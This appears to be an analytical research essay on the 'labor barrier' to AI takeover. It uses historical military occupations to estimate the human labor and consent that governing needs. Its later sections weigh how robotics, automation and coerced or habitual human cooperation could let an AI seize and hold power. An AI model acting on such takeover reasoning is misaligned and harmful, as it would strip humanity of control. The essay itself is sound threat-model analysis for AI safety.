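On 1 December 2026 the defence minister, Israel Katz, said that Israel would keep 70% of Gaza as a security zone without residents or homes until Hamas disarms, according to Xinhua's *Israel says to keep control of 70 pct of Gaza* (2026). The army has also dug a ditch and built an embankment along the southern part of the Yellow Line. Soldiers need much less information to guard an emptied area, because they don't have to work out which residents belong to Hamas and can treat anyone a camera detects as a possible attacker.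 Machines that are good at keeping people out are therefore more useful there than in a city, but Israel has obtained this advantage by driving people out of their homes.

*Israel prepares for renewed Gaza ground offensive* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that nearly all of Gaza's people now live in the remaining area, where Hamas has been rebuilding its government. Israel can find and kill individuals there from outside. Katz announced on the same day that a strike had killed a deputy head of Hamas's aerial unit. He also said that the army itself would very likely have to disarm Hamas. That would mean sending soldiers in to search for its weapons.

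## What work does an occupation need besides force?

If Israel's army disarmed Hamas, somebody would still have to run Gaza's water supply, hospitals, schools and courts. Every occupation involves such work, which takes far more people than occupiers usually send. Occupiers have mostly managed by keeping the existing officials, teachers and police in their jobs. Germany reportedly administered occupied Denmark with 89 of its own people, because Danes did nearly everything else. Software could now do much of the paperwork, but someone still has to mend a water main, nurse a patient or evict a tenant in person.

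### The duties

An occupier takes over the ordinary work of a state. It has to keep order, run courts, get food to the shops, keep water and electricity flowing, and staff clinics and schools. It has to collect taxes to pay the people who do these things. It has to register births, addresses and property, and settle disputes between neighbours or between landlords and tenants.

Force ratios leave out most of the work an occupation needs besides force. If 150 of every 1,000 inhabitants are of school age and each teacher has 25 pupils, the schools need 6 teachers per 1,000 inhabitants. That is more than twice the world average of about 2.6 sworn police officers per 1,000.

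International law sets minimum duties for an occupier. Article 43 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, quoted in full in Dinstein's *The maintenance of law and order in occupied territories* (2011), requires the occupier to restore public order and safety as far as possible and to respect the laws already in force "unless absolutely prevented". Sassoli, in *Legislation and Maintenance of Public Order and Civil Life by Occupying Powers*, reads the article as also covering civil life and public welfare and protecting local institutions.

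The United Nations text of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 is more specific, with separate articles on children, food and medical supplies, public health and relief. The occupier must ensure food and medical supplies to the fullest extent of its means, according to Infoplease's *Geneva Convention (IV)*. It may dismiss officials and judges, but it may not punish those who refuse to work for reasons of conscience. The occupier is to look after schools and public health together with the national and local authorities, which presupposes that residents will do most of the work.

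### Eighty-nine Germans in Denmark

The number 89 comes from Rowland White's book *Mosquito*, which the blogger Bruce Charlton quotes in *"Soft" totalitarianism in the Third Reich* (2025). Charlton adds, without giving a source, that Norway required 3,000 Germans despite its smaller population. Denmark had 3.85 million people before the war, according to EHRI, a European network for Holocaust research, and Norway had about 3 million.

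Denmark: 89 ÷ 3.85 ≈ 23 German administrators per million inhabitants

Norway: 3,000 ÷ 3 = 1,000 per million

Both figures are uncertain. The Danish figure of 89 clearly excludes German troops, and the Norwegian figure may include jobs that the Danish one leaves out. But the gap is so large that some of it is probably real. If the true Danish figure were five times as high, Norway would still have had almost nine times as many German administrators per inhabitant.

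Denmark surrendered within hours of the German invasion on 9 April 1940 and kept its king, government, courts and police. Germany dealt with Denmark through the German embassy, as if it were still a foreign country. Norway fought for two months, its king and government escaped to London, and Germany put its own commissioner in charge.

In *Collaboreren op niveau*, a comparison of German occupation regimes, Lammers distinguishes three levels at which an occupier can work with a conquered country: the government, the top civil servants and business leaders, and local and regional officials. Lammers concludes that, other things being equal, both sides gain more or suffer less when they cooperate at a higher level. An occupier that works through a government has to supervise a few ministers instead of hundreds of mayors.

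Germany benefited greatly from the arrangement in Denmark. Danes supplied it with food, weapons, machinery, cement and ships, and their government outlawed the Communist Party and interned its members. Østergård's *Swords, Shields or Collaborators?* reports that exhausted German soldiers went there to recover and called it the "cream front". Danish politicians cooperated because they thought resistance was useless and hoped to spare the country something worse. Few Danes cooperated out of sympathy for Nazism, and the Danish Nazi Party won less than 2% of the vote in the free election of March 1943. Falling unemployment and rising food exports also helped sustain cooperation, according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Denmark under German Occupation*.

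The arrangement partly broke down in the summer of 1943, after strikes and sabotage. The Danish government resigned on 29 August rather than accept new German demands. The ministries' top civil servants then ran the country without ministers or a working parliament, so Germany still did not have to provide its own clerks, tax collectors and teachers.

The Germans lost the cooperation of the Danish police long before that of the civil service. *Wie die Made im Speck?*, a study of the police in the port of Esbjerg, finds that by September 1943 the Germans no longer trusted Danish officers to solve cases of sabotage and spying, and the Gestapo took over. In May 1944 Werner Best, the senior German official in Denmark, demanded that the Danish police guard 57 businesses against saboteurs. The Germans later deported a large number of policemen to concentration camps and replaced them with a corps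 of Danish collaborators. Cooperation with the police may have broken down sooner because an officer guarding a factory against the resistance was helping the occupier much more openly than a clerk who paid pensions.

Norway shows that this order isn't fixed. Norwegian police officers found it hard to avoid becoming a useful tool for the Germans, while teachers organised a resistance movement that largely kept Nazi propaganda out of the schools. The ministries fell in between. According to NL Times' *Dutch officials cooperated closely with German occupiers during WWII* (2023), the historian Gert Jan van Setten found that civil servants in the Netherlands, whose government had also fled to London, cooperated closely with the occupier. A "staggering" number of German administrative measures stayed in force after the war.

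At Denmark's ratio, administering 8 billion people would take about 185,000 outsiders, and at Norway's it would take 8 million. Even the larger number is a twentieth of the 160 million soldiers and police that the American counterinsurgency ratio implies for the whole world. But if Denmark had only 20 public employees for every 1,000 inhabitants, each of the 89 German administrators there depended on more than 850 Danes who kept going to work.

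### Japan, Germany and Iraq

The Americans used much the same method in Japan after 1945. Japan surrendered with its emperor, ministries and police in place, and General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters gave its orders to the Japanese government, which carried them out. A few thousand administrators supervised more than 70 million people, probably fewer than 100 administrators for every million.

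No national government survived in Germany for the Americans to work through. Their officers moved into town halls, appointed mayors and dismissed officials who had belonged to the Nazi Party, then had trouble running the offices without them. The American zone probably started with several hundred military government staff per million inhabitants. In 1946 the Americans handed most of the judging of former Nazis to German tribunals, which had to process questionnaires from every adult in the zone.

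The Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led administration that governed Iraq from 2003 to 2004, had perhaps one or two thousand staff for about 25 million people. This was again fewer than 100 per million, roughly as in Japan, but the authority had much less of a government to work through. Looters had stripped many ministries before it arrived. In May 2003 its first order barred senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs, and its second dissolved the army, putting several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. After protests the authority agreed to pay many of them monthly stipends, although they no longer provided security. The United States then spent years training new Iraqi forces.

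Iraq's collapse had other causes, including too few foreign troops and hostility between Sunnis and Shiites. Most ordinary civil servants also kept their jobs. But similar numbers of American administrators achieved very different results in Japan and Iraq, so the size of an occupier's own staff is a poor measure of how much labor an occupation needs. Residents supplied nearly all of that labor in Japan, and the Americans had to hire and train replacements for the residents they dismissed in Iraq.

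These cases don't prove that dismissing officials makes a country harder to govern. Occupiers tend to keep local governments where they expect obedience, and obedient countries need fewer outsiders anyway. Denmark after August 1943 is slightly better evidence, because the country and the occupier stayed the same. As Danish cooperation in police work declined, the Germans had to do more of the policing themselves.

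### Can a conqueror make an industrial country pay?

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argues that invaders can exploit a modern population at a profit, contrary to the common assumption that such a population is too organised and too nationalist. He studies the German occupations of both world wars, the French in the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet rule in eastern Europe, and finds that ruthless invaders can repress opposition and compel an industrial society to cooperate politically and economically.

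In his account, development makes a society easier to control. A subsistence farmer can hide his grain and live off his own land. A factory worker in a city depends on wages, shops, electricity and transport, all of which the occupier can cut off, so he has more to lose by refusing to cooperate. His employer also already keeps records of what he earns and makes.

According to Liberman, conquest did not pay when the country was too poor, or when the occupier lacked the will to be ruthless, put strategic aims ahead of profit, or ran out of time to develop the economy before exploiting it. Even under good conditions, the conqueror gets less from a captured economy than from its own. If it can mobilise 40% of output at home and 20% in the conquered country, each unit of conquered output is worth half as much to it. He considers one half a conservative estimate of a vassal's economic value relative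 to that of a committed ally.

France was the most lucrative country Germany occupied. Its payments to Germany between 1940 and 1944 were among the largest international transfers ever recorded, according to *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*. Financing them required the equivalent of a 16% cut in French consumption for twenty years. The French government in Vichy raised the money through its own treasury and central bank, so Germany did not need many tax collectors of its own.

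In a review, *Vassals can be good for you*, the historian Alex Danchev challenged Liberman's argument by asking whether conquest paid in Bosnia, Chechnya or Gaza. Most of these costly wars fall outside Liberman's conditions, because the places were poor or the attackers were not there for the money. A better objection is that the German occupations in the west lasted only four or five years, during a war that many people at first expected Germany to win, and cooperation weakened as its defeat became likely. An occupier that wants to stay also needs more than profit, and military occupations have failed at their long-term aims more often than they have succeeded.

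People can cooperate with an occupier without being loyal to it, which matters for the labor barrier. Danes who voted against the Nazis and Frenchmen who hated the Germans still went to work, partly because they would otherwise have gone hungry and partly because the occupier's army could punish them if they stopped.

### Russian rule in occupied Ukraine

Russia can send officials from its own large state, and in occupied Ukraine it has used them alongside local ones. After it declared four Ukrainian regions annexed in September 2022, it extended its laws, courts, pensions and school curriculum to the parts it held.

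Russia had already begun to send administrators. In June 2022 Vitaly Khotsenko, who ran a department at Russia's industry ministry, became prime minister of occupied Donetsk. A month later Anton Koltsov, who headed the regional government of Vologda in northern Russia, took the same post in occupied Zaporizhzhia. Moscow also assigned Russian regions to rebuild particular towns, and St Petersburg became responsible for Mariupol. Russia relied on residents for lower posts where it could. When Russian soldiers abducted the mayor of Melitopol in March 2022, the occupiers replaced him with a member of the city council.

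Teachers were harder to replace. Many left or refused to teach the Russian curriculum, and Russia offered teachers from its own regions much higher pay to take their places. It also sent police. Each teacher or police officer sent from Russia leaves one fewer there unless Russia trains another, so schooling and policing, like a garrison, use the occupier's own workers.

Russia has also made residents come to its officials. Pensions, medical insurance and secure home ownership increasingly depended on a Russian passport. In March 2025, Russia ordered Ukrainians without legal status under its rules to obtain it or leave by 10 September. To register everyone, an occupier would otherwise have to send people to every door, as Xinjiang's government did. If a diabetic can't get insulin without a passport, she will go to the passport office herself, where one clerk can process many people a day.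 The clerk also collects her photograph, address and family details for the police.

Digital checks have not removed the need for people either. In "filtration", the Russian name for screening Ukrainians who leave or cross occupied territory, officers take fingerprints and photographs and search phones for messages, contacts and pictures. Software can recover deleted messages and compare names with a database, but officers still question anyone who looks suspicious and decide whether to detain them.

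The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station shows how hard it is to replace specialists. Russian troops captured it in March 2022, but its Ukrainian staff knew how to run it. Russia's nuclear company, Rosatom, pressed them to sign new contracts and brought in some people from Russian plants. In February 2024 it barred those who had refused to sign. The six reactors have not supplied electricity to the grid since September 2022, mainly because of the danger from the fighting. Rosatom has therefore not had to run the whole plant at full power without the workers who left.

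### Desk work and work on the spot

The table separates tasks that software could do from those that need a person, or a very capable robot, on site. Most of the duties involve both.

| Duty | Work that software could do | Work that needs someone present |
|---|---|---|
| Public order | Taking reports, issuing permits | Patrolling, stopping fights, making arrests |
| Courts and disputes | Filing, researching the law, drafting rulings | Seizing property, evicting people, guarding prisoners |
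| Food | Calculating rations, planning deliveries | Farming, driving, unloading, handing out food |
| Water and power | Billing, watching for faults | Replacing pipes, cables and pumps |
| Health | Keeping records, booking, some diagnosis | Nursing, surgery, delivering babies |
| Schools | Timetables, marking, some lessons | Looking after young children |
| Payroll and taxes | Calculating and paying what people owe | Inspecting goods, collecting from people who refuse |
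| Registration | Issuing documents, finding duplicates | Checking identities, finding people who don't register |

AI systems can already do much of the work in the middle column. In Denmark, that included the work of the senior civil servants who kept the ministries running after August 1943. They were few, but they could have delayed German orders, lost files or warned people. An occupier with good administrative software would depend much less on such officials. It would still depend on the far larger number of nurses, drivers and electricians, each of whom has less power to obstruct it.

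Software can also make it easier to compel the people in the right-hand column. If wages, rations and rent all pass through one system, the occupier can stop an electrician's pay the day he misses work, without sending anyone to his house. But stopping his pay doesn't restore the power. If most of the electricians stay home at once, the occupier has to replace them or make concessions.

### What a ruthless occupier could leave undone

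An occupier that didn't care about the residents could avoid much of this labor. It could close schools, stop paying pensions, stop hearing civil disputes, treat only patients whose work it needed, and let services decay. Russian rule continued in occupied Donetsk in the summer of 2025 even though many homes had running water only one day in three, after the war had destroyed the canal that supplied the region.

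How much of this work an occupier can omit depends on what it wants from the population. If it needs people to run its power stations, it has to feed them and keep them reasonably healthy, and they will work less reliably if their children are starving. If it only wants to stop them from interfering, it can neglect nearly everything, but it would then need its own machines to do the work those people had done, including making and repairing the machines.

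Neglect can also create more work for the occupier's soldiers. In Poland, Yugoslavia, Greece and Ukraine, where German rule was far more brutal than in Denmark, large numbers of partisans fought the occupation forces in open battle. Harsh treatment was not the only cause, since mountains, forests and outside support also helped the partisans. But many people in the east could expect to lose their jobs and homes even if they cooperated, whereas a Danish clerk who cooperated could expect to keep his.

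## How far does military automation remove the labor barrier to AI takeover?

So far, military automation has weakened the labor barrier mainly by replacing human judgment. Software can already do much of the watching, flying and deciding that drone crews, camera operators and officials do, and it is improving quickly. People still do most of the loading, repairing, searching and arresting, and any of them could refuse to do it for an AI. The barrier would fall only if large numbers of machines did this work, could be maintained without willing human help, and were under an AI's control. Informed estimates of when that will be possible differ by decades.

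### Who thinks the barrier would hold?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems without bodies could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely.

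Several hundred million AI workers would exceed the 160 million soldiers and police that the counterinsurgency ratio implies for the whole world. But they would need people or machines for all physical work, such as carrying batteries or searching cellars. Karnofsky thinks they may well have the machines, because he expects humans to use AI systems throughout the economy, potentially in control of many robots and weapons.

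Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, answered Karnofsky in the comments of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He doubts that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers could build an army from nothing, because large factories need permits, local officials ask what they are for, and workers would realise what they were making. This is a good reply if the AI starts without machines, but it is weaker if armies build the machines for their own purposes, as Ukraine, Russia and the United States are doing. Lee agrees that people could be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything, so he would keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure.

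Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about people using AI to seize power, but it addresses the same labor barrier. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Robots that fully replaced soldiers could obey a single person, who would no longer need the army's consent. Automating other jobs could also make strikes ineffective. The report says that this would take AI far more capable than today's.

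In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a population of AI systems that, along with the chips, power stations and robots that support it, could keep making copies of itself if every human died. She thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. In a debate with Cotra in Asterisk, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

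An AI might not need to be self-sufficient to take over. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep firm control of the world while still depending on humans for important physical tasks.

### Judgment, physical work and consent

People who fight and occupy territory use judgment, as when an analyst decides whether a man in a video is carrying a rifle. They do physical work, such as fitting a warhead or handcuffing a prisoner. They also consent to serve, when they could instead refuse, desert or warn the other side.

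An AI can supply judgment itself, but it needs machines to do physical work. It can't consent on anyone's behalf, though it no longer needs the consent of people it has replaced. The table shows what people contribute to each of the eight tasks of fighting and occupying, and how much of that AI could take over with existing machines.

| Task | Judgment | Physical work | Whose consent | What AI could supply |
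|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the enemy | Interpreting video and signals | Launching and repairing drones | Drone crews, analysts | Most of the judgment |
| Striking | Choosing targets, steering | Arming and loading weapons | Drone and gun crews | Much of the judgment |
| Supplying | Planning, driving | Packing, unloading, repairs | Drivers, depot staff | Planning and some driving |
| Holding ground | Deciding when to fire | Clearing cellars, digging | Infantry | Watching and firing across open ground |
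| Guarding | Watching screens | Responding to breaches, handling prisoners | Guards | Most of the watching |
| Identifying people | Matching faces and records | Visiting and searching homes | Officials, informants | Most of the matching |
| Arresting | Deciding whom to detain | Restraining and transporting people | Police | Part of the judgment |
| Administering | Deciding cases, keeping accounts | Nursing, repairing pipes | Officials and residents | Much of the desk work |

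AI could supply some judgment for every task, but it could do much less of the physical work, especially in the last four tasks, which make up most of an occupation. Identifying and administering also depend on residents' cooperation.

### Why remote control matters

Once software can do an FPV pilot's job well, an army can copy it to thousands of drones. Replacing the soldier who arms the drones would take a dexterous robot, and the army would need one for each team.

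Moving a soldier from a trench to a screen therefore protects him, but it also puts him in a job that software could take over later. The army still employs him in the meantime. Most of Ukraine's ground robots, for example, already have remote drivers. Better software could replace many of those drivers without a new kind of robot, though people would still have to load and repair the vehicles. It could also replace many of the soldiers who watch border cameras and fire remote guns. A count of today's workforce can overstate the labor barrier because it gives remote pilots the same weight as mechanics, who are harder to replace.

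Automating the remote jobs would still leave about half of an FPV team and three-quarters of the people who keep a Reaper in the air.

### How much judgment can AI supply?

The Remote Labor Index offers some evidence about office work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025, when the index came out, to 15.8% in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the company's new model, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

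Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the projects. Running an occupied town would also be harder than most freelance projects, because officials have to deal with missing records, people who lie and problems that last for years. But the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so administrators may not stay hard to replace.

Military decisions are harder to test. An essay in the US Army War College's War Room (2025) suggests that machines may eventually make even wartime decisions. It questions the argument that commanders should keep control of the most important choices because human intuition is fast and accurate in ways that experts can't fully explain. Whether or not armies should let machines decide, an AI without human officers would only need its own decisions to be good enough to win.

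AI is also getting better at controlling robots. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and this result suggests the brains are improving fast. But motors in a simulation don't wear out, and much of Lee's scepticism is about hands, durability and repair.

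### What would have to be true for the barrier to fall

The labor barrier would fall if four conditions held at the same time:

1. Machines can do the work of fighting and occupying without human crews.
2. There are enough of these machines.
3. They stay in working order without the help of willing humans.
4. An AI controls them.

None of the first three holds today. The fourth is separate, because an army could replace its soldiers with millions of crewless robots that all obeyed its generals rather than an AI.

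An AI that controlled machines would still lack a workforce if those machines needed human crews. A drone can fly without a crew only until someone has to replace its battery. Even the robot that reportedly held a Ukrainian position for 45 days went back to its crew every two days.

### Are there enough robots?

Many military machines don't need a human shape, but work in cellars, stairwells and hospital wards may require something close to one. Lee told Asterisk that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do a lot if people gave other machines bigger knobs.

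The number of humanoid robots is rising rapidly, but estimates of how fast vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, 19,100 and more than 22,000. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports a count of nearly 25,000 by the research company IDC. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report that puts shipments from China alone at more than 40,000.

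Most of these robots are not replacing workers yet. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that more than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and collecting training data. Another 19% guided visitors or helped in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots counted. The Chinese industry report says the sector has moved past small trials into routine use, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes robots working on trial factory lines.

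Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots as good as human bodies existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes fairly predictable once it starts. The table extrapolates annual doubling for robots that could each replace one soldier or police officer, which today's robots cannot do. It assumes that 50,000 are produced in 2026 and that none wear out. The targets are the worldwide forces implied by the ratio in occupied Germany (about 18 million) and by the counterinsurgency manual (160 million).

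| Growth in yearly production | Total passes 18 million | Total passes 160 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2034 | 2037 |
| Quadruples every year | 2031 | 2032 |

Few industries could keep up such growth for long, because factories, motors and batteries would run short. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years. However, a robot that worked day and night could replace several people on shifts, so fewer robots might be enough. Cost might not be the main obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with large-scale production.

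If good robots existed, it might take only a decade or so to make enough of them. It is harder to predict when they will be good enough and how often they will break.

### Who would repair them?

Suppose 160 million robots each needed a two-hour repair every week. That would take 320 million hours of work a week, or 8 million full-time technicians. If each robot needed the same repair only once a year, about 154,000 technicians could do it. More reliable robots would therefore need far fewer technicians, even if they were no better at fighting or making arrests.

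Lee's favourite example of slow progress is Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements. When he saw them six years earlier, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but that still hasn't happened. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects reliability, repairs and the human labor of looking after the robots all played a part.

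He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of the work in many jobs and hire people for the rest. A cheap robot bolted to a factory floor can do most of a task if someone brings it the parts. The remaining work is scattered, so a few people in one place could not do it all. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Other people have to climb poles, crawl under buildings and repair cables.

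Cotra wondered whether a mostly automated AI economy might need only thousands of humans, while Lee thought it would need tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people, but she expects the number to shrink and would like researchers to measure it. The number matters because Cotra and others worry about AI systems that manipulate or coerce people into helping them, and an AI would find it much harder to rely on millions of reluctant workers than on a few hundred.

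Some of these workers also know things that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production is so profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning by trial and error, as a new employee would. But AI could learn this kind of knowledge in chip factories before it does in the older or less profitable industries that those factories depend on.

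### Who could still refuse?

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that American soldiers are very loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of each other, so a president who wanted to seize power illegally would get little help from them. He also mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. He thinks robots could remove the obstacle of soldiers' loyalty by replacing soldiers, and AI could remove the obstacle of popular discontent by replacing the rest of the workforce.

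Partial automation might weaken these obstacles long before machines could do everything. Suppose machines replaced 90 of every 100 soldiers and the remaining ten were mechanics. If the mechanics stopped work, the machines would soon stop too, so each mechanic would have more power than a soldier had before. But the ruler would have only ten people to pay, watch or threaten instead of 100. The mechanics might also be less likely to refuse orders, since a mechanic who changes a drone's motor doesn't have to see whom it kills. Similarly, Danish clerks cooperated with the Germans for longer than the police did.

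Empires have long tried to reduce this kind of refusal. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 essay about military technology and political power, describes how they recruited police from a different ethnic group than the people under their control, so that the police would be more willing to use violence. Autonomous weapons could reduce refusal on a much larger scale.

Replacing soldiers with machines helps a human ruler more than it would help an AI. A mechanic willing to repair drones for his own government might still refuse to repair them for an AI that had overthrown it. The AI would need his cooperation for as long as the machines needed human repair.

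### Would an AI need to occupy anyone?

An AI might not want to govern people. The outcomes that Karnofsky counts as defeat include killing people and containing them. Killing them would not require an AI to run their courts and schools, and containing them might require only some of that work. The high force ratios include the work of protecting residents, so they could greatly overstate how many police and soldiers such an AI would need.

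One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that occupation matters less in modern wars between states. In this view, China could win a war against the United States by destroying the forces and factories that support American power in the Pacific, without sending troops to Indiana. But China would still have its own people to run its power stations and factories, while an AI with no people would need another source of labor.

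Another commenter argues that no practical number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile local population, unless the attacker was willing to kill or displace them. Israel's emptied zones in Gaza suggest that displacement makes ground easier to guard with machines, but it also removes people who might have worked there.

An AI that removed the people living around every mine and power station would need fewer police and teachers, but more robots to do the work of miners and electricians. Cotra points out that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. An AI would therefore save labor by avoiding occupation only if it could already do without the work of the people it would have occupied.

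### Would people keep cooperating?

Many people might do useful work for an AI without deciding to support it. Electricians maintain data centres because it is their job, and one of Lee's readers points out that warehouse workers already pack whatever items software assigns them. If such workers kept doing their jobs after a takeover, as Danish officials did under German occupation, the AI would not have to replace them.

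Lee doubts that an AI could easily recruit people to help it take over. In another discussion on Understanding AI, he argues that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and meet face to face, while an AI would start with no friends and could not meet anyone in person. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that an AI could talk millions of people into joining it, but it applies less to people who keep doing their jobs because they need the wages.

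But the Danish officials worked under the threat of the German army. Even at occupied Germany's low ratio of constables to people, policing the whole world would take about 18 million constables. Cooperation can lower the labor barrier a great deal, but an AI would still need people or machines to provide the remaining force.

Cooperation can also end suddenly. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power*, which Davidson cites, that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side. Each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. If workers under an occupation behave similarly, many who privately oppose it will obey while it looks secure, then stop together when it looks weak. An AI that still needed human technicians would face this risk however many soldiers it had replaced.

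Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly what it told them. He believes this could become possible a decade or more before affordable robots can do everything people do. During that time, the AI would have enough judgment to run the society but would still depend on tens of millions of people for physical work. Lee doesn't think people would tolerate this, or at least hopes they wouldn't.
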